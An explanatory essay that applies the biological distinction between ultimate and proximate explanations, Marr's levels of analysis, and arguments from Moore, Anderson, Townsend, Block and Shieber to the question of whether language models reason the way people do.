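# Ultimate and proximate explanations of behaviour, and whether AI systems reason the way people do

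## What a behaviour is for and how it is produced

Ultimate and proximate explanations are two ways to explain why an organism behaves as it does. An ultimate explanation describes why a behaviour exists, including the effects that led selection to favour it and the history of that selection. A proximate explanation describes how an individual produces the behaviour: what triggers it, what happens inside the individual, and how the individual developed the capacity for it. The mechanism is the organised set of parts and steps that produce the behaviour. Biologists drew the distinction for animals, but it also bears on whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems reason the way people do. An AI system may give the answer a person would give, but whether it reached that answer the way a person would is a question about mechanism. Someone can know a good deal about what a behaviour is for without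 knowing the mechanism that produces it.

In the standard example, from *Cause and Effect in Biology*, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1961) asked why the warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. He listed four causes and called them equally legitimate. The warbler eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. It has inherited a constitution that makes it migrate in response to certain cues, whereas the screech owl nesting next to it lacks this constitution and stays. The shortening days had made the warbler ready to leave. On the 25th, a cold air mass came through on northerly winds, and the sudden drop in temperature triggered its departure. The shortening days and the cold air are Mayr's proximate causes. The lack of winter food and the inherited constitution are his ultimate causes, because natural selection built them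 into the species over many thousands of generations.

Mayr's placing of the genes is a little awkward, because they belong in a proximate account too. On 25 August, the warbler's genes are helping to build and run the body that responds to day length. But only the ultimate account explains how warblers came to have those genes when screech owls did not.

Thom Scott-Phillips, Thomas Dickins and Stuart West (2011), in *Evolutionary Theory and the Ultimate–Proximate Distinction in the Human Behavioral Sciences*, used the example of a crying infant. A proximate explanation is that infants cry when they are cold, hungry or apart from a caregiver, and that the crying depends on activity in brain regions involved in emotion. The ultimate explanation is that crying brings care and protection, and infants who received these were more likely to survive. The infant need not know or intend any of this,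 because a purpose in the ultimate sense is a fact about a behaviour's past effects.

### Tinbergen's four questions

Two years after Mayr's paper, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen set out four problems in the study of behaviour in *On Aims and Methods of Ethology* (1963). Three of them, causation, survival value and evolution, were problems the biologist Julian Huxley had already named for biology. Tinbergen added ontogeny, the development of the individual. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, groups the four in what is now the usual way, with causation and ontogeny as proximate explanations and survival value and evolution as ultimate ones.

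| Tinbergen's question | Kind | The warbler | The crying infant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causation: what sets the behaviour off, and how does it work? | Proximate | Shortening days and then cold air act on the bird's physiology | Cold, hunger or separation acts on the brain |
| Ontogeny: how does it develop in the individual? | Proximate | The response to day length forms as the young bird matures | Crying increases over the first weeks of life, then declines |
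| Survival value: how does it help the animal survive and reproduce? | Ultimate | The bird escapes a winter without insects | Crying brings care and protection |
| Evolution: what is its history in the lineage? | Ultimate | Migration probably arose in birds whose ancestors stayed put | Young mammals of many species call when a parent is away |

Tinbergen's questions fit Mayr's distinction less neatly than the table suggests. Tinbergen himself called his classification "pragmatic rather than logical", and Taborsky (2014) quotes him with approval in *Tribute to Tinbergen*. Taborsky points out that survival value is one of the things that drive evolution, so the two can't be alternatives, and that the way an animal develops has its own mechanism, effects on fitness and evolutionary history. *Mayr and Tinbergen* goes further and denies that Mayr's distinction ever divided Tinbergen's questions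 into two pairs. On that reading, Mayr mainly wanted to show that evolutionary biology cannot be reduced to the physical sciences.

A more damaging complaint is that the word "ultimate" is ambiguous. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, argues that biologists have used "proximate" and "ultimate" for two different distinctions. Mayr stressed the distinction between immediate and historical causes, while many later biologists have in mind the one between mechanism and adaptive function. A trait can first evolve for a reason other than its current function. Feathers help a bird to fly, but dinosaurs that could not fly had feathers too, probably for warmth or display. Someone who asks for the ultimate explanation of feathers might want to hear about flight or about those dinosaurs. Haig would abandon the term "ultimate cause", and Mayr himself, according to Nesse, later preferred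 to speak of evolutionary explanations.

The term is too well established to avoid, but its ambiguity is easy to resolve. A behaviour exists because an effect it had in the past caused its bearers to leave more descendants, and an effect it merely happens to have today does not explain how it arose.

### Why selection leaves the mechanism open

Natural selection works through effects. Suppose that a population contains two heritable variants, A and B, of the mechanism behind some behaviour, and that A's share of the population is *p*. Bearers of A leave on average *w*<sub>A</sub> offspring, bearers of B leave *w*<sub>B</sub>, and offspring inherit their parent's variant unchanged. In the next generation A's share is

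*p*′ = *p* *w*<sub>A</sub> / (*p* *w*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *p*) *w*<sub>B</sub>)

How A and B work affects the formula only through the numbers of offspring. When those numbers are equal, *p*′ = *p*, so selection does not change how common either variant is, and any change comes from chance.

Bats, birds and insects evolved flight separately, an example of convergent evolution, and their wings are built differently. A bat flies on a membrane of skin stretched between its long fingers and its body. A bird flies on feathers that grow from its arm and from a hand whose bones have partly fused. An insect's wing is a thin, boneless outgrowth of its outer casing, and in flies and bees the main flight muscles move the wings indirectly, by deforming the middle part of the body. Flight brought all three groups much the same benefits, such as reaching food and escaping predators, so someone who knew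 only the benefits could not work out which kind of wing an animal has.

Such a person could still work out that any wing has to push enough air downwards to hold the animal up, so it will be broad for its weight and stiff enough not to fold at each beat. An ultimate explanation narrows the range of possible mechanisms without identifying the actual one, and other facts narrow it further.

Energy use is the most general of these, because energy spent on one thing is not available for another. Suppose A and B produce exactly the same behaviour, but A takes more energy to build and run, so animals with A leave 1% fewer offspring. The ratio of A to B then shrinks by 1% in each generation, and after a thousand generations it is less than a twenty-thousandth of its starting value. So the claim that selection does not distinguish between mechanisms holds only for variants that are equal in all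 their effects on reproduction, not for all variants that produce the same behaviour. Speed also matters. Mayr notes that an instant correct reaction to an enemy or to food gives greater fitness than a slower or incorrect one, so selection works against any mechanism that gets the right answer too late.

Ancestry is a different sort of constraint, because selection has to start from what is already there. The wings of bats and birds contain the same main arm bones because both groups descend from four-limbed animals that walked on those bones. Insects had no such bones to modify. Tinbergen recommended comparing species to find out whether a similarity comes from common descent or from convergent evolution. The answer matters for any inference about mechanism. If two closely related sparrows do the same thing, they probably do it in the same way, but the inference is much weaker for a sparrow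 and a bee.

Two mechanisms that produced the same behaviour in the conditions an animal's ancestors met may produce different behaviour in new conditions. Mayr describes two birds that both normally end up among their own kind. A young cowbird grows up in the nest of another species, perhaps a song sparrow's, yet it seeks out other young cowbirds as soon as it is independent, though it has never seen one. A newly hatched goose accepts as its parent the first moving object it can follow. In Mayr's account, the cowbird inherits a definite pattern to look for, while the goose inherits only the capacity to acquire one. The goose's method works because the first moving thing a gosling meets is nearly always a goose, but a gosling hatched in front of a person will follow the person. The same method would be useless to a cowbird, because the first moving thing it meets is a bird of another species.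 The more varied the conditions in which an animal's ancestors had to succeed, the fewer mechanisms would have worked for them.

An experimenter can use this last point to find out which cue a warbler responds to. In the wild, shorter days and scarcer insects arrive together, so a warbler that leaves in late August might be responding to either. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits two or more rival hypotheses equally well. More evidence may settle the question. If the experimenter keeps a warbler under lamps that hold the day at its midsummer length and cuts its food, the two hypotheses predict different things. Psychologists who study animals face the same problem when one behaviour could have quite different cognitive causes.

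Ultimate explanations can be underdetermined by the evidence too. Giraffes use their long necks to reach high leaves, and males also swing their necks at one another in fights over females. Natural selection might have favoured long necks for either use. We can't tell which from the fact alone that giraffes have long necks and use them in both ways.

### Answering one question with the other

One explanation of why people cooperate is that they fear divine punishment. As a proximate explanation, this may well be true of many people. They believe that a god watches them and will make cheats suffer, and the fear this causes stops them cheating. But it doesn't explain why cooperation evolved. Cooperating means giving something up, and a person without the fear could benefit from other people's help without doing so. We would therefore still need to explain why a tendency to have this fear spread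 or persisted.

Fear of a god may have spread because people who felt it cheated less and so avoided punishment by their neighbours. Or groups whose members shared the belief may have outlasted groups whose members did not. Both are ultimate explanations, because each names an effect that could have made the tendency more common. But each would work nearly as well if shame or fellow feeling kept people honest instead. An ultimate explanation therefore doesn't determine which emotion produces the behaviour, just as the benefits of flight don't determine how a wing is built.

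People also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a purpose because they have discovered a mechanism. Mayr quotes the physiologist Jacques Loeb on why tadpoles grow legs. Earlier writers had called the legs an adaptation to life on land. Loeb pointed out that feeding thyroid gland to a tadpole makes its legs grow at any time, even when it is too young to live on land, and he treated this result as a replacement for the older view. But the two explanations are compatible, since tadpoles have a hormonal system that grows legs because legs suit them to life on land. Mayr thought many heated arguments about the "cause" of something in biology would never have started if the opponents had noticed that they were answering different questions.

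### When causes run both ways

Fifty years after Mayr's paper, Kevin Laland, Sterelny and colleagues argued in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (2011) that the warbler had been a conveniently easy case. The seasons shape migration without being affected by it, so a biologist can study the selection and the physiology separately.

The peacock's tail is harder to divide into ultimate and proximate causes. Peacocks have their tails because peahens preferred to mate with males that had them, so the preference is part of the ultimate explanation of the tail. But in each living peahen, the preference is also the proximate cause of her choosing one male over another, and it has been shaped by inheritance and her own experience. The preference has its own ultimate explanation too, which is that males' tails varied and the variation correlated with fitness. Laland and colleagues call this reciprocal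 causation, and they find it well beyond courtship. Earthworms, for instance, change the structure and chemistry of their soil, which then alters the selection on their organs for water balance.

They add that selection can act only on variants that arise, and that the way a body develops makes some variants likelier than others. When small fish called sticklebacks colonised lakes left by retreating glaciers, many populations adapted quickly in the same way, and features of how the pelvis develops may have helped. To explain why these fish evolved that body rather than another that would have served as well, a biologist has to look at the proximate process of development.

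The replies mostly defend the distinction and do not dispute the examples. Dickins and Barton (2013), in *Reciprocal causation and the proximate–ultimate distinction*, argue that Laland and colleagues' own case relies on the distinction. Gardner (2013), in *Ultimate explanations concern the adaptive rationale for organism design*, argues that proximate explanations concern adaptive mechanism, that ultimate explanations concern adaptive rationale, and that the two are quite distinct. Gardner thinks the confusion comes from reading Mayr too literally, so that anything that happened during evolution counts as an ultimate cause, even random drift (change in a trait's frequency due to chance alone).

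Drift is a fair test of the definitions, and Gardner seems right that a trait that spread by luck has a history but is not *for* anything. On the peacock, the defenders have the better argument about the distinction itself. The peahen's preference helps explain both her choice of a mate this spring and the existence of long tails in her species, but these are different things to explain, so sharing a cause does not make the two explanations the same. The critics do not really deny this. In *More on how and why*, Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2012) endorse the view that answers to how and why questions complement each other. They object to a further belief that grew up around Mayr's scheme, that students of evolution can ignore development, and they have a strong case against it.

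West and colleagues complained that some research on human cooperation "mixes up two different questions (how and why)", because it offered punishment and social learning as reasons why cooperation evolved. The researchers they criticised replied that punishment changes who prospers, and so changes what selection favours. The same could be true of the fear of divine punishment. If believers punish cheats, cheating becomes less advantageous, and a tendency to cooperate will then spread more easily. In that case the fear is part of the ultimate explanation, but showing this requires evidence that the fear affects who does well, not just that people feel it.

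### From cash registers to language models

Explanations of machines that process information can be divided in a similar way, and cognitive scientists usually use the division proposed in 1982 by David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes his three levels. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and the step-by-step procedure the system uses to reach or approximate that solution. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

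Marr illustrated his three levels with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds instead of, say, multiplying, because shoppers expect the total to be the same whatever order the goods are entered in, and expect to pay nothing if they buy nothing. Addition meets both expectations. At the algorithmic level, the register may store prices as decimal digits and add them column by column from the right, carrying when a column exceeds nine, or it may store them in binary. At the implementation level, gears, transistors or a shopkeeper with a pencil may do the adding.

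Philosophers call it multiple realisation when different kinds of mechanism carry out the same function or capacity. An extreme example is a machine that Danny Hillis and Brian Silverman helped to build from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set for children, which plays noughts and crosses as an ordinary computer can. Multiple realisation is easy to confuse with underdetermination, which concerns what someone is in a position to know rather than how the world is, because the first often leads to the second. A customer who sees only correct totals cannot tell which procedure the cash register follows, though a mechanic who opened it could.

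The levels constrain one another. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) presents an early version of the scheme with four levels and describes them as only nearly independent, because the choice of algorithm depends on the problem and on the available mechanisms. Evolution is partly constrained in the same way, by ancestry and by the disadvantages a trait brings.

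Marr's computational level resembles an ultimate explanation, but the two differ. Both involve asking what something is for, and both leave the procedure open. Ku and colleagues compare the computational level with the way biologists understand organisms through the pressures that shaped them. The paper *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* emphasises that this level covers both what the system computes and why. The "what" describes the system as it is now, regardless of its history. A cash register adds, whoever made it and why. The "why" concerns how well the computation suits the task, which does not show that anything selected it for that task. Feathers suit flight, for example, but they first appeared in dinosaurs that could not fly. For the warbler, a computational account might be that the bird works out the time of year from the length of the day, and that day length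 is a reliable guide. The ultimate explanation adds that birds which left in good time had more descendants than birds which did not.

Most current arguments about machine reasoning concern language models. A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple connected units, trained to predict text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Given some text, the network returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A surrounding program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The training objective is the quantity that training adjusts the network to improve. In the first and longest phase, this is accuracy in predicting the next token, and it plays roughly the role for the network that selection plays for an animal. *Deflating Deflationism (2025)* objects to the common use of "it just predicts the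 next word" as a complete account of what such a model does, because the phrase is only a very general description of a training objective that covers many different tasks. Some of the text to predict is arithmetic, for example. To continue "17 + 25 =" correctly, a network must produce 42, and the objective rewards it equally whether it carries the one, recalls the sum from its training text, or uses a method unfamiliar to people.

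## What proofs and thought experiments show about judging from behaviour

In *Psychological Explanation* (1968), the philosopher Jerry Fodor distinguished weak from strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure. A decimal and a binary cash register give the same totals by different procedures, so they are only weakly equivalent. People who say that a language model reasons as humans do usually mean something close to strong equivalence, but their evidence is often that its answers match human answers, which bears directly only on weak equivalence.

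### Two ways to add

Suppose one machine adds by looking up answers in a table. The table has 10,000 entries, one for every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. Given 17 and 25, the machine goes to row 17, column 25, and prints the 42 it finds there. A second machine adds in columns, as children learn at school. It adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes the 2, carries the 1, and then adds 1, 2 and the carried 1 to get 4.

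The machines agree on all 10,000 sums. If the two numbers are 10*a* + *b* and 10*c* + *d*, column addition adds *b* and *d*, carries any ten to the next column, and ends with 10(*a* + *c*) + (*b* + *d*), which is the sum. The table holds the same number because its maker put it there. An observer who sees only the answers to these problems cannot tell which machine produced them.

The machines need very different amounts of storage. No entry in the table is larger than 198, so each of the 10,000 entries fits in 8 bits and the whole table takes 80,000 bits. The column adder needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a few rules about carrying. To handle three-digit numbers, the table must grow to a million entries, while the column adder only has to repeat its steps once more.

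The machines may also differ in timing. If the first machine can go straight to any cell, it takes the same time to answer 12 + 25 and 17 + 25. The column adder has to carry in the second sum, so it takes longer on that one if carrying requires an extra step.

The two machines also give different results for longer numbers. The table has no entry for 100 + 1, whereas the column adder gives 101. They are weakly equivalent only for numbers up to 99, and any claim of weak equivalence needs to state such a range. Damage would make them behave differently even within that range. If the table lost its entry for 17 + 25, it would fail on one sum, whereas if the column adder lost its entry for 7 + 5, it would fail on all 199 sums that put a 7 above a 5 in either column.

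Strong equivalence is harder to pin down, because a procedure can be described in more or less detail. LibreTexts' *Architectures against Homunculi* imagines researchers trying to work out the steps inside a calculating black box. Their first experiments might suggest three successive steps, but each could turn out to consist of smaller ones. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed ending the analysis at the basic operations provided by the system's architecture, which are like the built-in commands of a programming language. Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, describes this architecture as the part of a mind that does not change directly when its knowledge or goals change. On Pylyshyn's view, strongly equivalent systems carry out the same steps using the same basic operations, but may be made of different materials. Whether an AI system must match people that closely to count as reasoning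 as they do is a separate question.

### Experiments on an unknown machine

The table and the column adder agree on a known range, but in practice an observer has seen only some of a system's answers and has to guess the rest. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, a chapter of *Automata Studies* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore worked out what such an observer can know.

Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. At each step, a machine receives an input and moves to a new state, which depends only on the input and the present state. It also gives an output that depends on its state. The experimenter can choose inputs and record outputs but cannot open the machine.

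Moore proved that no finite experiment can single out an unknown machine of this sort, because some other machine would always have given the same results, even though a further experiment would tell the two apart. If the experiment is *L* steps long, a second machine can contain a copy of the first and a counter, behave like the copy for *L* steps, and then start giving different outputs. The second machine needs extra states to keep count, but the experimenter doesn't know how many states the unknown machine has. Choosing each input based on earlier outputs doesn't help, and neither does testing several copies of the unknown machine, because the counter can always run past the end of the experiment.

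So a finite set of right answers does not establish even weak equivalence. A cash register that has totalled a million baskets correctly might show zero for every basket after that.

The counter takes up states, however, and Moore obtained much better results for cases where the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states. If two machines with at most *n* states each behave differently, some sequence of at most 2*n* − 1 inputs will reveal the difference. If a machine has two buttons, at most ten states, and a switch that returns it to its starting state, an experimenter can try all 2<sup>19</sup>, or 524,288, sequences of nineteen presses, resetting the machine after each. The results determine how it will respond to a sequence of any length. Without such a limit, no algorithm can identify every machine, though a large share of them can still be identified (*Automata, experiments with*,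 Encyclopedia of Mathematics). Engineers use these ideas in practice, and *Model Learning* (Vaandrager, 2017) describes methods for building a model of a software or hardware component from its responses, provided that the tester can return it to its initial state.

The reset matters because a test can destroy the information it was meant to obtain. Consider a machine with four states, one of which lights a lamp. The first button sends states 1 and 3 to state 4, where the lamp is on, and state 2 to state 1. The second button sends states 1 and 2 to state 3, and state 3 to state 4. If the lamp is off, the machine is in state 1, 2 or 3, and for any two of these there is a button that would distinguish them. But pressing the first button makes it impossible to tell whether the machine had been in state 1 or 3, and pressing the second does the same for states 1 and 2. Moore used a machine like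 this to show that one experiment on one copy may not reveal the starting state. Researchers can avoid this problem more easily with a language model than with a person, because they can put a hundred questions to a fixed model in a hundred fresh conversations, whereas a person remembers the earlier questions.

Moore's positive results are little use as they stand for anything as complicated as a brain or a language model. A memory of 100 bits can be in about 10<sup>30</sup> different states, and nobody could try all the input sequences needed to identify a machine with that many. Even a complete experiment would reveal only the machine's behaviour. From that, the experimenter could work out the smallest machine that behaves this way, but the actual machine may be a larger one that produces the same outputs in a different way.

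### Changing the code

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about what happens in the mind when someone pictures a scene. Some held that a mental image has a spatial format, rather like a picture. Others held that the mind stores images as abstract propositions, such as "a lamp stands on a table", in the same format it uses for the meaning of sentences.

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not settle whether mental images are pictures or propositions. He had earlier favoured the propositional theory, but here he defended the picture theory against the charge of incoherence. He built a deliberately bold version of it, in which images are grids of coloured dots linked to each other and to strings of words. One objection to the picture theory was that people can call up an image from its meaning, such as "my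 living room", without searching through a pile of pictures. In Anderson's model, they can do this because the strings of words serve as an index to the images.

His more general point was that a claim about a representation cannot be tested alone. A theory has to say how information is represented and also which processes operate on it, and a theorist who changes both together can keep the predictions the same. The argument takes only a little algebra. Let *E* be the process that turns a stimulus into an internal state, *T* the process that transforms that state, and *D* the process that turns the result into a response. The whole system computes *DTE*, reading from right to left. Now choose any map *f* that translates each state into a different code, with an inverse *f*<sup>−1</sup> that translates it back without loss. A rival theory says that the system uses the new code, with these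 processes:

*E*′ = *fE*, *T*′ = *fTf*<sup>−1</sup>, *D*′ = *Df*<sup>−1</sup>

The new *T*′ translates a state back into the old code, applies the old process, and translates the result into the new code. Putting the three together gives

*D*′*T*′*E*′ = (*Df*<sup>−1</sup>)(*fTf*<sup>−1</sup>)(*fE*) = *DTE*

because each *f*<sup>−1</sup> cancels the *f* next to it. The same cancelling happens between any number of successive processes, so the rival theories give identical outputs for every input. Moore's two machines would come apart if the experiment went on long enough. These never do.

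Suppose *T* doubles a number in decimal and *f* translates decimal into binary. The decimal machine turns 17 into 34, so the binary machine must turn 10001 (17) into 100010 (34). It could translate to decimal, double the number and translate back, or it could just write a zero on the end. The formula *fTf*<sup>−1</sup> determines what result the new process must produce, but not how it produces it.

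Anderson thought that considerations of parsimony and efficiency might show whether people have one code or separate codes for visual and verbal information. But he thought that only decisive physiological evidence could show whether a given representation was pictorial or propositional.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. One of the five fallacies he listed was the assumption that an invertible function links the states of the rival theories. That assumption often fails. For example, the proposition that a cat is next to a tree does not specify which side the cat is on, but a picture must put it on one side or the other. Many pictures therefore correspond to one proposition, and no function can recover the right picture from it. If people stored the scene as a picture, they should be able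 to say which side the cat was on. A defender of propositions can add one about left and right, but would then be proposing a different theory, and would still have to explain why people store that detail when nobody has asked for it.

Pylyshyn's reply, published in 1979, drew on strong equivalence. If a theorist may invent whatever process the data require, almost any representation will do. A theorist who fixes the basic operations in advance has much less freedom, and can then predict how long a task takes and which tasks are hard. For example, adding a zero to the end of a number doubles it in binary and multiplies it by ten in decimal. If we know that a machine adds a digit quickly and performs other operations slowly, the time it takes to double a number and to multiply one by ten is evidence about whether it uses binary or decimal.

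A regularity in behaviour may also come from outside the architecture. In an example of Pylyshyn's, a box of unknown construction emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short pulse, except after a certain pattern of long and short ones. The box is sending English words in Morse code, in which two short pulses stand for *i* and one for *e*, and the regularity is the spelling rule "*i* before *e* except after *c*". The same box would produce a different pattern if it sent different words, so someone who looked for the cause in its circuits could spend years without finding it. Pylyshyn argued that many experiments on imagery have the same flaw. When people take longer to scan between distant points in an imagined scene, they may be simulating what they know about real scenes, which would tell us little about the format of the image. He proposed changing what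 people believe about the situation. If the effect changes too, it is not part of the architecture.

*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* takes a stricter position than either critic. It argues that researchers can choose between competing computational models only if the types of state in the models correspond to types of brain state. It therefore recommends studying mental procedures and the brain together.

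Anderson's algebra is correct, and his critics did not need to dispute it. It shows that input and output alone cannot identify the code in which a system stores its information. The rival systems it produces have matching states and change state in step, so it does not show that any two mechanisms can mimic each other. The critics showed that input and output can identify the code given further assumptions about basic operations, or about what each code must leave out.

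### When timing can tell

Timing evidence can also mislead. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, Saul Sternberg (1966) gave people short lists of digits to remember, then showed them another digit and asked whether it had been on the list. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to their response time. Sternberg concluded that people compare the new digit with the remembered ones in series, one after another. It seemed that if they compared it with all of them in parallel, each extra digit would not add a fixed amount of time.

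In the early 1970s, the mathematical psychologist James Townsend showed that a parallel process can produce exactly the same times as a serial one. Suppose comparisons take a random amount of time, and a comparison in progress has the same chance of finishing in the next instant however long it has been running. Let *v* be the rate at which a single comparison finishes when it has the mind's full capacity. In the serial model, comparisons run one at a time, so the gap between finishes averages 1/*v*, and *n* comparisons take *n*/*v* on average.

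In the parallel model, all *n* comparisons start at once and share a fixed capacity, so each runs at the rate *v*/*n* and their combined rate is *n* × *v*/*n* = *v*. When one finishes, the remaining *n* − 1 share its capacity and each speeds up to *v*/(*n* − 1), so the combined rate is still *v*. As in the serial model, the gaps between finishes average 1/*v* and the total time averages *n*/*v*. If 1/*v* is 38 milliseconds, both models predict Sternberg's result. They also predict the same spread of times around the average, so more data from the same experiment would not distinguish them.

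In a 1990 paper subtitled *Sometimes They Look like Tweedledum and Tweedledee but They Can (and Should) Be Distinguished*, Townsend argued that serial and parallel processing can be told apart. In 1995 he and Georgie Nozawa described a method that slows down two processes separately and then together. Suppose a person has to detect two features before responding, each feature normally takes 200 milliseconds to detect, and making a feature faint adds 100 milliseconds. If the person detects them in series, the response takes 400 milliseconds with both features clear, 500 with one faint, and 600 with both faint. If the person detects them in parallel, the response has to wait only for the slower detection, so it takes 200 milliseconds with both features clear and 300 with one or both faint.

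| | Both clear | One faint | Both faint |
|---|---|---|---|
| In series | 400 ms | 500 ms | 600 ms |
| In parallel | 200 ms | 300 ms | 300 ms |

The total times alone would not show whether the process is serial or parallel, since a parallel process could simply be slow. The two can be told apart because making the second feature faint as well adds another 100 milliseconds to a serial process but no time to a parallel one. This inference depends on the assumption that dimming one feature slows only the detection of that feature. If that assumption holds, an experiment on behaviour can decide a question about mechanism that Sternberg's experiment could not.

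### The lookup table and Turing's test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a conversation test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably identify it. Turing regarded passing as enough to show intelligence, but did not claim that every intelligent thing could pass.

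Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who edited the volume containing Moore's chapter, argued in their preface that a machine could in principle pass Turing's test by looking up its replies in a dictionary with a suitable response to every possible input (including everything said so far). This isn't what we ordinarily mean by thinking, so they suggested that a better definition would involve "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses".

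The philosopher Ned Block worked the objection out in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). An hour's typing can contain only finitely many characters, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Imagine that a large team of programmers lists them all and keeps those in which one party's remarks are sensible. To make the replies consistent, the team might choose the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on for the rest of the hour.

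The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might say, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares it with someone who appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but is copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know this, his results are no longer evidence of his skill.

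From this, Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about. A lookup table does not count as intelligence, but many other kinds of internal process may. Block imagines Martians who talk, trade and write journal articles as we do, but have quite different psychological mechanisms. He argues that denying they are intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism".

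The obvious problem with the machine is its size. Block considers a rough estimate that assumes 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences in an hour's conversation. That makes 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) allows for longer remarks and arrives at a table with about 10<sup>17,500</sup> entries. He adds that the table would have to store pauses as well as words, because a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would notice a machine that answered both equally fast.

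Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, turned the question round and asked how long a conversation the largest possible table could cover. Stuart Shieber put the information in speech at about 5 bits per word, so that a conversation at 200 words a minute carries some 16.7 bits per second. There are then about 2<sup>16.7*t*</sup> different conversations lasting *t* seconds. A memory of *N* bits cannot hold a separate response for more than *N* of them, so

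*t* ≤ log<sub>2</sub> *N* / 16.7

Shieber supposed a memory as big as the universe that stores one bit in every Planck volume, a unit many orders of magnitude smaller than an atom. It would hold roughly 5 × 10<sup>183</sup> bits and run out of replies after 37 seconds. A universe ten times as old, and so ten times as wide, would add about half a second. The limit falls to about 27 seconds after allowing for the time a signal needs to cross the memory. At a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, a memory a mile in radius would last 5.6 seconds. Adding storage barely raises the limit because every extra second of conversation multiplies the storage required by about 100,000.

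Block's answer is that the machine needs only to be logically possible. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly, and a definition fails if it misclassifies any case we can coherently describe. He also doesn't think it matters that the machine works only for tests up to a fixed length, because people have a limit too. Few people could pass a test that lasted ninety years. If someone amends the definition to exclude any system that needs such enormous storage, Block replies that this adds a condition on what happens inside the system, and he set out to prove that such a condition is necessary.

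Both arguments succeed because they address different questions. Block shows that intelligence doesn't consist in sensible conversation. The philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, reply that Turing was not offering a definition, and claimed only that a machine that does well in his test does in fact think. A machine that could not exist is no counterexample to that claim. Shieber's calculation shows that a judge who has talked to something for an hour can safely rule out that it holds a complete table of conversations.

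The same formula applies to language models. A model made of a trillion 16-bit numbers takes up 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, enough for a complete table covering about 2.6 seconds of conversation. Such a model is therefore not looking up the whole of a long exchange, but it might still recall many pieces of its answers and combine them by some simple method. Block suggested a hybrid with a modest number of stored conversations and a bag of tricks like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning the user's statements into questions. McDermott objected that nobody had ever found a set of tricks that would shrink the table enough without doing serious research on language and knowledge. Tricks good enough to do so would no longer obviously be mere tricks.

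McDermott also doubts that a complete table would have to be as stupid as Block says. Programmers routinely speed up programs by computing results in advance and storing them. Suppose cognitive scientists had a computer model of a human mind, and an automatic procedure converted it, one step at a time, into a table of all its possible replies. McDermott sees no point in the conversion at which intelligence clearly disappears, so he thinks we should grant the table whatever mental states we grant the model. His argument seems more convincing about where the replies come from than about what happens when the table gives one. The model did the thinking when it worked out the entries, just as Aunt Bertha's programmers did in Block's version. But McDermott is right that the table's entries need explaining, and every plausible explanation involves an intelligent process.

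### Inferring goals from what an agent does

When we say that a chess player wants to win, we are making a claim about what causes the player's behaviour as well as about the behaviour itself. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) showed that even a record of what an agent would do in every situation fits quite different accounts of its goals.

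An agent can be modelled as a reward function *R*, which scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them, and a planner, which turns the reward into choices. A rational planner chooses the action *a* with the highest expected total reward, *Q*(*a*). An anti-rational planner always chooses the action with the lowest. If the anti-rational planner is given the reward −*R*, every total changes sign, so it chooses the *a* that makes −*Q*(*a*) smallest, which is the same action the rational planner chooses under *R*. Similarly, a chess player who wants to win and always chooses the best move for that goal plays the same moves as one who wants to lose and always chooses the worst move for that goal.

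A third agent has no preferences and follows a fixed list of moves. More observation cannot rule out any of the three, because they behave the same way in every possible situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account does not help. Turning the rational account into the anti-rational one takes two minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple. A realistic account of a person, with many preferences and many kinds of bias, is likely to be more complicated than some of the absurd accounts. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake and what counts as a preference.

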